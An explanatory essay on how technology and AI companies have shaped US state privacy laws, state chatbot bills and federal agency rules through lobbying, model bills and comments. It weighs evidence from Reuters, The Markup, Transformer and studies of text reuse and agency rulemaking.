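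## How did technology companies come to draft state privacy laws?

Technology companies mostly tried to stop state privacy laws until 2018, when California passed one anyway. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents see the personal data a company holds on them and opt out of its sale, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Amazon had opposed it. Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021) quotes a 2018 internal update in which the company's policy staff said they would "strongly prefer no regulation" but, if a law became inevitable, would seek amendments to narrow it as much as possible.

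The Internet Association, a trade group whose members included Amazon, Google and Facebook, then spent nearly $176,000 in one quarter on lobbying in California, largely to weaken the law before it took effect. EFF, which opposed the effort, reports that it failed. Companies could still try to get milder laws passed elsewhere. In late 2019 a lawyer for technology companies in California phoned Kirk Cullimore, his state senator in Utah, and suggested that Utah adopt a business-friendly privacy law. Cullimore told Feathers and Ng (2022), in *Tech industry groups are watering down attempts at privacy regulation*, that the lawyer sent him some wording and he introduced it as a bill. He wouldn't name the lawyer.

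### From Washington to Virginia

Legislators in Washington, the home state of Amazon and Microsoft, were already working on a text that companies could accept. The Washington Privacy Act of 2019 borrowed from the European Union's data protection law, but lobbyists narrowed the rights it gave consumers and added broad exemptions. *Laboratories of Capture*, a set of seven case studies by Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland for the reform group Issue One, describes Microsoft as the leader of this effort. Its president phoned legislators, and one of its policy directors marked up the final draft and crossed out sections he didn't like. The state attorney general's office asked for a private right of action, which lets individuals sue under a law instead of leaving enforcement to public officials, but legislators left it out.

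The bill died that April anyway. Legislators reintroduced it in later years, and it kept failing while local privacy and consumer groups fought it.

Virginia's legislature passed a similar law within weeks in early 2021. Its chief sponsor in the state senate, Democrat Dave Marsden, told reporters that Amazon had written the first draft and that he got the text from Meade Spotts, a lobbyist for the company. A Virginia lawyer who advises the National Consumer Law Center said consumer advocates learned of the bill shortly before it passed. Zeng and colleagues say the Washington bill laid the groundwork for Virginia's, but they don't compare the wording.

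Amazon chose Marsden because he had already sponsored a bill it had drafted, which let small automated vehicles carry packages from delivery trucks to homes. He recalled that the company was "surprised how easy that went". The delivery law may well have been harmless, but it gave Amazon a sponsor it could go back to, much as Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying would predict.

Amazon's political donations in Virginia rose from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020. Amazon had also chosen the state for its second headquarters and promised more than 25,000 jobs, so legislators had reason to be friendly to the company even without the donations.

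Marsden relied on Stacey Gray of the Future of Privacy Forum to answer technical questions. Amazon helped to fund the forum, a think tank, and had recommended it to him. Marsden told a committee that the forum received some corporate money, but Zeng and colleagues report that he didn't mention Amazon's referral. The forum says that Amazon is one of more than 200 donors and that donors don't set its agenda. After the law passed, Gray joined a ten-member committee that advised on how to implement it. So did a former lawyer for the State Privacy and Security Coalition, which represents large technology, retail and advertising companies. No consumer or privacy group had a seat on the committee.

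Marsden conceded that the people most affected by the law had written it. "But there wasn't anybody else trying to write anything," he told Feathers and Ng.

### What the clauses do

Virginia's law generally lets companies use personal data until the customer objects. Suppose a weather app has a million users and only 5 percent respond to a privacy choice. The app can sell data on 950,000 people if users must opt out of the sale, but on only 50,000 if they must opt in. More than 5 percent would probably agree if the app asked directly, but the default would still make a large difference. Companies have also lobbied against requiring websites to honour a "global opt-out", a single setting that would let people object once instead of on every site.

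Only the attorney general can enforce Virginia's law. Amazon said it opposed letting people sue because state officials should handle complaints. Trade groups elsewhere have warned that people would sue without having to prove any harm. That's a reasonable worry, but an attorney general's office can pursue only a few cases at a time, so a company might expect to escape its notice.

A cure period gives a company time to fix a violation before the state can penalise it. Virginia's law allows 30 days. Vermont's 2026 law, which has much the same structure, allows 60, according to National Law Review's *Vermont Makes 23* (2026). If the weather app broke the law for a year and stopped within the cure period, it might pay no penalty for that year. The cure period protects firms that make honest mistakes, but it also lets a firm wait for the attorney general to notice a violation before spending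 anything to correct it.

Definitions and exemptions determine how much of a company's business a law covers. If a law counts only exchanges for money as sales, the weather app can trade its users' data for advertising services without "selling" anything. Reuters reported that Virginia's bill also let companies build marketing profiles from people's internet searches and contained exemptions for collecting and analysing smart-speaker recordings without consent. Amazon says it doesn't sell its customers' data, so a right to opt out of sales would have little effect on its business, while a limit on what its speakers could record might affect it a lot.

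The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health information and precise location, which many state laws bar companies from using without consent. *The Tech Industry Playbook* (2025), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, argues that consent rules have done little to stop abuse, and compares them with Maryland's 2024 law, which bans the sale of sensitive data even with consent. Under a consent rule, a weather app could sell the location of everyone who tapped "agree" on a pop-up. Maryland's ban is easier to enforce because nobody has to decide whether a tap was real consent, but it also stops people from trading their location for a free app if they want to.

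### How the template spread

The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* reviewed bills, testimony and lobbying records in more than 20 states in the spring of 2021. It found 14 states with bills built on Virginia's framework or a weaker one. Bills can share a framework without sharing wording, so the 14 states may not all have copied Virginia.

A year later, Feathers and Ng looked at all 31 states that had considered privacy bills since 2021. They counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms that had represented five big technology companies or two of their trade groups while the bills were pending. Many states don't require lobbyists to say which bills they worked on, so many of them may have been working on other issues. The hearing records are more informative. The State Privacy and Security Coalition asked Hawaii's legislators to drop a bill because it wasn't close enough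 to Virginia's, and the Internet Association encouraged Minnesota's legislators to "mirror" the Virginia law. In Alaska, Microsoft filed comments, and so did five groups it belonged to.

Outside text probably has the most influence in small, part-time legislatures such as Alaska's and Utah's. Utah's law went from introduction to signature in less than a month in 2022. Cullimore presented the revised text at a hearing with Anton van Seventer, a coalition lobbyist who had worked on the text and appeared as counsel. Cullimore said openly that business had given a lot of input. Five technology companies had 23 lobbyists registered in the state during the 2021 and 2022 sessions, while Consumer Reports was the only advocacy group that called for stronger protections at the hearings.

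The Alaska bill was stronger than Virginia's, and industry groups wrote to legislators urging them to adopt Virginia's text instead. In March 2022 a Microsoft policy director gave the House Judiciary Committee a 30-minute presentation on data privacy and answered members' questions throughout the meeting. The bill went no further. Zeng and colleagues count this as a victory for the industry, and it may have been one, but bills often die in committee. They also count the passage of a weak law in Utah as a victory, which makes it unclear what outcome they would consider a defeat.

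Some large percentage increases in lobbying spending involved small sums. Microsoft's spending in Montana rose by 19,000 percent, from about $200 to $40,000.

Connecticut better illustrates how lobbying can change a bill, because a stronger version came first. In 2020 the Senate majority leader, Bob Duff, introduced a privacy bill with a private right of action. He recalled a hearing room filled with every lobbyist he had ever known in Hartford. That bill and a revised version in 2021 both failed. The law that passed in 2022 closely resembled Virginia's, and its sponsor acknowledged negotiating the compromise with Andrew Kingman of the State Privacy and Security Coalition. Consumer Reports supported it only to prevent something weaker. Industry lobbyists then offered Connecticut's law to other states as a model. A New Jersey senator, Raj Mukherji, said they pushed it as an alternative to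 a stronger bill he had written, according to The Record's *In patchwork of state privacy legislation, tech lobby sees a single battlefield*.

### What Amazon wrote about its own lobbying

In a 2021 investigation, Reuters concluded that Amazon had killed or weakened privacy protections in more than three dozen bills across 25 states. Reuters reviewed hundreds of internal Amazon documents and interviewed more than 70 people involved in the legislation. One of the documents, from 2018, listed the goal of changing or blocking laws that would "impede growth for Alexa-powered devices", the company's voice-controlled speakers.

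These papers are excellent evidence of what Amazon wanted but less reliable evidence of what its lobbying achieved, because the staff who wrote them reported to executives who measured their performance. In 2017, for example, an Amazon policy manager asked the governor of Illinois to veto a bill that required companies to get permission before tracking phones, and forwarded a trade group's letter that warned about the effect on jobs. The governor vetoed the bill, citing jobs, and Amazon's policy team claimed credit. But days earlier Amazon had announced a search for a second headquarters, which Illinois wanted for Chicago, so the governor might have vetoed the bill even if no lobbyist had contacted him.

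The evidence is stronger for a 2017 Washington law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and voice recordings. Emails between legislators and Amazon's lobbyists show that legislators inserted alternative language from Amazon and other firms, often word for word. Amazon then wrote in an internal document that the law would have "little, if any" direct impact on its practices. The bill's sponsor called it the first of its kind to protect individual rights over biometric data. This case comes closer than most to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture because the evidence includes successive versions of the text, a record of who asked for the changes and the company's own view of the result.

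Amazon replied that the story's premise was flawed and that Reuters had relied on early, incomplete drafts. It said the 2018 goals were out of date and that it had opposed only "poorly crafted" state bills, partly because it wanted a national law. When Reuters asked which federal privacy bill it had supported, Amazon didn't name one.

### The case for a common template

A company with customers in every state has to follow each state's privacy law, and every difference between the laws means more work for its lawyers and engineers. Much of that cost is the same for small and large firms. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, calls the patchwork of state laws unworkable in the long term and wants Congress to replace it with a single standard. Until then, states could limit the differences by copying each other's laws. Kingman told Maine's legislators in 2023 that a clear template already covered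 nearly a quarter of the American population and that departing from it would isolate the state's economy.

This is a good argument for uniform laws, but not specifically for Virginia's. EPIC's *State Data Privacy Act* (2024), written with Consumer Reports, starts from Connecticut's text and replaces the clauses EPIC considers weak. States could all adopt that version instead. Companies can also choose to extend one state's rule to everyone. In 2020, Amazon let all its American customers request their data, a right that California had created.

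The industry has not always asked for uniform state laws. In 2023 Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican senator in Montana, wanted to model his bill on Connecticut's law. Kingman praised the draft at a hearing but privately urged him to abandon the Connecticut model. Three months later, Kingman was recommending that same model in Maryland. The coalition seems to have wanted the weakest law that each state would accept. Zolnikov objected that his state deserved the same protection as others, and he kept most of what he wanted.

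Marsden defended the Virginia law by saying that "before this, consumers had nothing". If so, the law could be an example of weak capture. How much the public lost depends on what would have passed otherwise. Marsden said nobody had offered an alternative in Virginia. Connecticut had one, but it had failed twice.

### Where companies lost or compromised

In Maryland, privacy advocates prevailed over the industry by drafting a model bill of their own. The state's 2024 law limits what data companies can collect and bans the sale of sensitive data. Its key provisions came from EPIC's model bill, according to EPIC's *The State Data Privacy Act*.

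Washington never passed the general privacy bill that Microsoft had promoted, but in 2023 it enacted the My Health My Data Act. That law requires companies to get consent before collecting or sharing health data beyond what they need to provide a service the customer requested. It also lets people sue under the state's consumer protection law.

In Maine, lobbyists for Meta and the cable company Charter helped draft a privacy bill modeled on Virginia's and Connecticut's laws to compete with a stricter one. The stricter bill generated 256 lobbying reports, more than any other bill that session, including the state budget. Neither bill passed in 2024.

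### State privacy laws in 2026

No state enacted a comprehensive privacy law in 2025, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Alabama and Oklahoma Introduce Virginia-Style Privacy Laws* (2026). Zeng and colleagues saw the absence of new industry-written laws that year as a clear sign that legislators were pushing back. But Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont passed comprehensive privacy laws in the first half of 2026, and Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) says all four generally follow Virginia's approach. By most counts Vermont was the 23rd state to pass one, although Mayer Brown's *Vermont Enacts Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law* (2026) lists it as the 24th.

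In 2024, Vermont's governor vetoed a privacy bill that included a private right of action, and the new law doesn't include one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* ranks the law among the broadest in the country, with extra protection for health data and a right for people to learn which third parties bought their data. But EPIC and Consumer Reports had urged legislators to vote against it and hold out for a stronger law.

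The best-known grades for these laws come from a scorecard that EPIC and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published in January 2025. EPIC's *States get failing grades for privacy laws, but tide may be turning* (2025) reports that eight of the 19 laws at the time got an F and none got an A, while LexisNexis (2025) lists nine Fs, including Virginia and Utah. Connecticut got a D, Maryland a B-minus and California a B-plus. The scorecard is independent of the industry, but EPIC takes a side in the dispute. It wrote the model behind Maryland's law and campaigns against Virginia's, so a high grade mostly means that a law contains what EPIC recommends.

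Some states have since tightened laws that began as industry templates. Moore & Van Allen's *Privacy in Bloom* (2026) reports that Virginia moved in spring 2026 to ban the sale of precise location data. Connecticut amended its law in both 2025 and 2026, and the 2026 changes altered exceptions that companies rely on, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). Carpenter and Moss expected a statute that favours an industry to be very hard to correct. These amendments suggest that it can be easier than they feared, at least on a subject that keeps attracting attention. However, neither state has added a general right for consumers to sue.

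Massachusetts may soon go further. WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026) reports that the House voted 146 to 0 in June 2026 for a bill that would ban the sale of precise location data. The bill would let people sue the largest holders of data and leave enforcement against smaller businesses to the attorney general. The Senate had already passed its own version 40 to 0. In *Lawmakers should finish what they started*, the ACLU of Massachusetts accuses technology companies of lobbying furiously to weaken the final text. That text was still pending in mid-October, when Suresh's *To maximize consumer protection, new data privacy law must include* (2026) argued that the law could not truly protect residents without a private right of action.

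## Are AI companies writing the laws on AI?

State legislators took up chatbots in 2026 much as they had taken up privacy a few years earlier. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in the year. Six bills in different states closely resembled one another, and Google supported at least three of them. In Hawaii, legislators made several changes Google had requested in writing. But while reporters published a draft by Citigroup, nobody has published one by Google, and the best available count of copied AI bills found little copying from model bills written by industry.

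### From California to six similar bills

California's SB 243 set much of the pattern. Since January 1, 2026, it has required companies to tell users that a companion chatbot isn't human and to have a protocol for mental health crises, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Companies must also remind minors every three hours. Governing reports that the bill lost support as legislators narrowed it considerably.

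Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. It would have barred companies from offering chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they could ensure the chatbots wouldn't encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. Newsday reported that Newsom thought the bill might keep minors from using chatbots at all. Trade groups had lobbied on both bills. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* found that the Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025, although that included work on many other bills.

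In March 2026, Oregon's legislature passed SB 1546, which lets individuals sue for damages set by statute, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reports that bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho were structured much like Oregon's but all contained similar wording that protected companies.

It isn't clear who copied whom. FastDemocracy's *Adopt the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) shows that Nebraska's bill had gone to a committee by January 23, so its sponsor can't have copied the law Oregon passed in March. Orrick notes that Idaho's law closely follows Nebraska's, yet Idaho's governor signed first. All six bills could be based on an unpublished draft, or legislators and lobbyists could have shared early versions between states.

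### What the protective wording does

Suppose a 14-year-old opens a homework app without logging in, and the chatbot inside it starts a romantic role-play with her. Transformer identified three ways the six bills tended to differ from Oregon's that could matter here. The app might be exempt because its chatbot is part of another product. If it weren't exempt, the rules for minors might still not apply, because she has no account that gives her age. If they did apply, her parents might be unable to sue under the law and have to rely on the attorney general to do so.

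Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots inside other services, which critics said could let Meta and Google avoid the rules for some popular products. Google argued that a broad definition would include features such as the AI in Google Maps that helps people find new places. That's a fair point, since people don't need to be reminded that Google Maps isn't human. But a companion chatbot is no safer for being inside a social media app. To separate the two cases, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* exempted a feature of other software only if it wasn't part of a social media platform and wasn't designed to simulate emotional companionship.

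The bills also limited the rules for minors to cases where a company had good reason to know a user's age. Arizona's bill applied them to "an account holder who is a minor", while Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty". Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, called such tests a "technical loophole". The Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, made the opposite complaint, that Hawaii's test could push companies to verify everyone's age or collect too much data about how people behave. Both objections have some force, because a company can't treat children differently without learning which users are children. Colorado's final law requires operators to estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods, according to a fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly (2026). That should protect more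 children but leave users with somewhat less privacy.

Nebraska's bill was among the most restrictive on lawsuits. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) explains that only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties from $1,000 to $500,000. The committee also changed "shall" to "may" in the enforcement clause, so the attorney general has no duty to act.

Critics said less about another clause, which protects the companies that build AI models. In Nebraska and Hawaii, a model's developer isn't liable under the law when another firm's chatbot uses the model and breaks the rules. Aidgentic, a small firm that builds on other companies' models, had asked Hawaii's legislators for nearly the reverse. It argued that holding it responsible for flaws in a model was like blaming a website builder for a flaw in the web browser. The clause benefits the largest AI companies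 at the expense of their business customers, and Stigler would have expected something like it. But Google didn't mention the clause in its written requests in Hawaii. It may already have been in the bill, or someone else may have asked for it.

### What Google asked for in Hawaii

In February 2026, Nahelani Parsons submitted Google's proposed changes to SB 3001, a bill on artificial intelligence, to two Hawaii Senate committees. Parsons supported the bill, calling it "thoughtful and effective." The same public file contains Tolentino's *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026), which gives the view of the state's consumer protection office. *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026) lists what the committees did next, and *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026) contains the final text.

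| Google's request | Committees' draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Remind users every three hours, not every hour | Every three hours | Every hour, if the company knows the user is a minor and doesn't show a permanent notice |
| Delete a "duplicative" clause on preventing suicidal content | Deleted as "duplicative" | Companies must report their protocols for preventing it |
| Delete a clause that Google read as allowing private lawsuits | Violations count as unfair or deceptive practices | Same, but with no private lawsuits |
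| Cover only people with accounts | Definition revised | Only people with accounts |
| Leave out chatbots inside other products | Definition revised | Covers only "AI companions" |
| Allow a year to prepare | Delayed to July 2027 | In force on signing |

The deleted clause doesn't look duplicative. The final law still requires companies to refer users who mention suicide to a crisis line, but that isn't the same as preventing a chatbot from encouraging suicide. Besides calling the clause duplicative, Google said it wasn't technically feasible. That is a better argument if true, but the committees gave only the first reason.

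Not every change that weakened the bill came from Google. The committees also deleted a ban on chatbot statements that could make minors think they were talking to a human, including statements that simulated emotional dependence. The state attorney general's office had recommended the deletion because the ban was vague and might violate the First Amendment. Google had praised the bill's limits on romantic or sentient personas for minors, so the deletion removed something the company said it supported. The consumer protection office also got changes, including limits on collecting minors' data.

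The industry was not united either. NetChoice, a technology trade group, opposed the bill in March. In *Hawaii SB 3001 Testimony in Opposition*, Bos (2026) approved of several provisions but argued that the bill went too far.

House and Senate negotiators rewrote much of the bill in April. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep* (2026) shows that they restored hourly reminders for minors and narrowed the whole bill from conversational AI to AI companions. The final bill defines a companion as a system that remembers past conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A general chatbot such as Google's Gemini might not do all three. If it doesn't, the final bill is better for Google than the exemption it asked for, although the negotiators may only have wanted to target the products that worried them most.

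This record is much better evidence of influence than similar wording is, but it doesn't establish capture. Some of Google's requests failed, others had sensible reasons behind them, and legislators heard competing advice from state agencies.

### Did Google write the other bills?

Google also supported the bills in Nebraska and Arizona. Transformer inferred from the similar exemptions that somebody had coordinated the six bills. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered its questions about the exemptions or any role Google had in shaping the bills. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said that tech lobbyists follow a well-documented playbook of supplying full bills and then using proxy groups to create an appearance of local support. The chatbot bills resemble earlier state privacy laws, but the sponsor of Virginia's privacy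 law said that Amazon had written the first draft, while no sponsor has said that Google wrote the first draft of a chatbot bill.

Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress told Transformer that he had not seen any model bill. He said Google works with lawmakers provision by provision and has been "consistent on what they want to see". That could explain the similarities without a template, because if the same company asks six legislators for the same exemptions, their bills will look alike. Google would still be influencing the text, but legislators would have more control than if they were given a finished draft.

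In February, Google, two business groups and the psychologist Mary Pipher testified for Nebraska's chatbot bill, and nobody testified against it. Nebraska Public Media's *Legislative committee hears proposals to regulate AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the committee considered another bill the same day, which would have made large AI developers publish their safety plans and report incidents. Tech Nebraska, part of the state chamber of commerce, called the chatbot bill a "constructive starting point" but opposed the safety-plan bill as "overly broad" and likely to conflict with federal efforts.

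Nebraska legislators put the provisions of a chatbot bill that Transformer had expected to die in committee into LB 525, a bill on the privacy of farm data. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) records the governor's approval on April 14. Like the change to the swaps rule, the chatbot provisions passed as part of a bill on something else, but they had already had a public hearing, and the committee had approved them 8 to 0.

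Five of the six bills became law. Idaho's governor signed in early spring, Colorado's on May 29 and Hawaii's on July 14. A tracker by Gluck and Fryc lists Georgia's bill as signed. Arizona's governor vetoed the sixth, HB 2311, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

The laws don't all favour companies to the same degree. Georgia's law covers chatbots inside other platforms without exemption, as Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) points out. Healthier Colorado, an advocacy group, published *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026), but other advocates thought the final version of the law was too weak, the Miami Herald reported.

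*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) found that the laws of 11 states and Hawaii's then-unsigned bill shared one basic structure, and that Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska had adopted the broadest definition of a chatbot, which isn't limited to companions. So the bills that critics called industry-friendly cover some products that stricter-sounding companion laws leave out. How much the broader coverage helps users depends on the exemptions.

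### The consumer groups' model bill

Consumer groups circulated their own model bill, which the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and the children's advocacy group Fairplay published in January 2026. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* reports that more than 70 organisations endorsed the model bill.

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) covers all chatbots and users of any age. It would bar companies from using people's chats to target advertisements and from training models on minors' chats. Companies would have to assess their chatbots every month for risks to users. People could sue over violations of the rules on privacy, data security and disclosure.

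The liability clause goes furthest. A company would have to pay for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if the company had taken all reasonable care. Winters and colleagues compare chatbots to a charger that starts a fire. But someone who sues over a charger normally has to show that it was defective, and this clause doesn't clearly require a defect. If the homework app's makers had tested the chatbot thoroughly and it still harmed the 14-year-old, they would be liable. The clause would give companies a strong reason to prevent harm, but it might also lead some to withdraw useful products.

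People outside the legislature also drafted this bill, taking language from existing laws and proposals wherever they could. Legislators should check it as carefully as they would a company's draft. It also gives them a competing text, which the sponsor of Virginia's privacy bill said he had lacked. The Young People's Alliance, one of the groups endorsing this bill, pushed for an alternative to SB 3001 in Hawaii.

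### How often do AI bills copy a model?

The chatbot bills attracted attention because they looked alike, so they don't show how common copying is across AI legislation. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2025), a study by the ACLU and Brown University, examined 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025.

They compared the bills with three pieces of model legislation. Workday, a large human resources software company, reportedly developed and promoted one. Another was ALEC's Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, finished in August 2024. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published the third in December 2023.

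The study measured text reuse sentence by sentence, ignoring sentences of fewer than ten words. Its program scored each pair of sentences from 0 to 100 percent, with higher scores for pairs that needed fewer insertions and deletions to match. A bill counted as highly similar to a model bill if at least ten of the model bill's sentences scored 80 percent or more, so a single borrowed definition would usually not be enough.

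| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

These matches total 25, or at most 1.4 percent of the bills. The civil rights group's model had more matches than either other model, although several of its matches were in Congress, where few bills pass. One was the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which followed the model almost sentence by sentence but left out its section on data security. The ACLU had endorsed that bill, so it has a stake in the subject, but it applied the same method to all three models.

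Matches with Workday's model fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. The Record had reported in 2024 that six state bills resembled the company's text, and Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition from advocates may have contributed to the decline. The 2025 figure covers only part of a year, but the Lawyers' Committee's figure rose over a partial year too, which makes the suggestion more plausible. Still, a difference of four bills could easily be due to chance, and Workday may have changed its strategy or its wording.

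The study's cutoff also affects the result. Connecticut's SB 2 was among the six bills The Record identified but fell below the cutoff, while an Oklahoma bill that The Record hadn't listed was above it. The count probably misses other copying. The researchers used only the latest version of each bill, so they might have missed copied drafts that legislators later rewrote. They also shortened the 245 longest bills to the passages around AI-related words. And comparing bills with published model bills can't detect the few changes a company might request in a hearing, as Google did in Hawaii.

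### Washington's attempts to override the states

The main dispute in Washington has been over whether states should regulate AI at all. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove its own version of the ban.

President Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) explains that his December 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to Utah legislators that an AI transparency bill was "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's agenda. This was the first known case of the White House directly pressing a state legislator on AI policy.

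An executive order can't displace a state law by itself, so the administration needs the courts or Congress to do that. The order also called for a national law, but one that would leave state child safety laws alone. This may help explain why chatbot bills kept passing.

Federal preemption of state AI laws would benefit AI companies more than an exemption in any single state. If Congress overrode the state laws and set no rules of its own, companies would face neither state nor federal AI rules. Federal rulings freed banks from state mortgage laws in a similar way. But the administration has its own reasons for wanting fewer rules, so companies may benefit from preemption without having caused it.

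AI companies spend money to influence federal policy. OpenAI's federal lobbying grew from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, which was less than half of what Intuit spent that year. Much more money has been committed to elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund launched eight weeks after the Senate vote, so the industry may have concluded that it needed more allies in Congress.

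### What surveys of AI lobbying can show

Two studies have tried to map the AI industry's influence more broadly. People run all the companies in these studies, just as people run Google and Workday.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for their 2024 study. Fifteen brought up agenda-setting (influence over what government pays attention to), 13 direct advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine the management of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would leave AI with weak rules or none, or with rules that favoured some policy goals over others. These counts measure what specialists were concerned about before most of the state bills appeared, not how often each kind of influence occurs or whether it works. Experts may also know little about bargaining they didn't take part in.

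In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news coverage instead. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common were shaping the public story, often by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and evading or contesting existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy.

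The choice of articles probably explains part of this result. Companies make their case in public around summits, and reporters quote them, whereas an edit to a definition in Honolulu rarely makes the news. The same argument can appear in many articles, so the number of instances depends as much on press coverage as on what companies did. Some of what Birhane and colleagues count isn't capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. A company that breaks copyright law hasn't shifted the law toward its interests unless it also gets officials to change the law or stop enforcing it.

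## How does industry shape the rules that agencies write?

A company that fails to get its wording into a statute can try again with the agency that applies the statute. Congress often leaves many details to the agency because legislators lack the time or knowledge to settle them, or can't agree. In a law on battery fires, those details could include the deadline for reporting a fire and whether a scorched casing counts as one. *Why Study Public Participation in Bureaucratic Policymaking* cites an estimate that agencies write upward of 90 percent of legally binding federal policy. The figure must depend on what counts as a policy, but agencies clearly make far more rules than Congress makes laws.

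Firms can reach an agency through formal channels, such as serving on advisory committees, commenting on proposed rules and testifying at hearings, and through informal ones, such as private meetings and social gatherings (Tai 2019). Companies also send engineers to the private bodies that write technical standards, which governments often build into their rules. Most of the evidence concerns comments, because agencies publish them.

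### Winning by sending more than anyone can read

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes information capture, in which a firm can gain control of a rule by supplying more technical material than others can check or answer. This requires no bribes or job offers, and it can work even on officials who are determined to resist.

Agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule. Courts have interpreted this as a duty to answer every significant comment, and they can reject a rule if the agency doesn't. In 1977 a federal appeals court overturned a food safety rule for whitefish partly because the Food and Drug Administration hadn't answered an important technical comment. The duty is more firmly established now, since the Supreme Court, as Levin (2025) explains, described responding to comments about a decade ago as a procedure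 that the Administrative Procedure Act itself requires.

An agency can't predict which comments a judge will consider significant, so it answers nearly all of them at length. Wagner reports that even for minor rules, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) typically wrote more than a hundred pages of responses. Congress asked agencies for only a "concise general statement" of each rule's basis and purpose, but no court seems to have rejected a rule because its explanation was too long.

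Companies have a similar reason to write too much. A company usually can't challenge a rule in court unless it raised the same objection in its comments, with specifics and evidence, so its lawyers include every argument they might need later. Unlike appeals courts, which limit the length of briefs, agencies accept comments of any length, and the company doesn't pay for the time officials spend reading them. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research that also found organised interests submitting massive comments that seemed designed to prepare for lawsuits.

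Opponents have to read all this material too. Suppose the agency proposes a ten-day deadline for reporting battery fires, and a manufacturer that wants ninety days files 3,000 pages of test results on the first day of a 60-day comment period. A consumer group's only engineer, who can check 40 pages a day, would need 75 working days but has about 43. The group also has to persuade its donors to fund an argument about cell temperatures. Wagner expects many such groups to drop out, sometimes halfway through.

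The agency is then left with a one-sided record, in which nobody has pointed out which of the manufacturer's claims are trivial or wrong. Officials don't have to give in on everything, but giving in on some points saves time and, because only the manufacturer is likely to sue, makes the rule safer in court.

Wagner thinks this can happen even if no company intends to overwhelm anyone. Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture, because their definition requires intent, although the public could lose just as much. Her account is mainly an argument about legal incentives, supported by examples from environmental rules. It therefore needs evidence that industry comments change rules.

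### Do business comments change rules?

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) provides the best-known evidence that industry shapes agency rules. It examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that only comments from businesses had an important influence on the final rules. Businesses also had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments. The rules attracted little public attention, with about 42 comments each, so the result may not hold for more prominent rules.

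Later studies cover many more rules and show a more complicated picture. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two thirds of the time. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), Love found that agencies often cite comments they reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups, and argued that they do this to protect their rules in court while keeping control of policy.

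That supports Wagner's claim that agencies write defensively, but is evidence against the idea that whoever sends the most material controls the rule. Still, a third of the citations came with a change, and a company that gets the one change it needs may not mind losing its other arguments.

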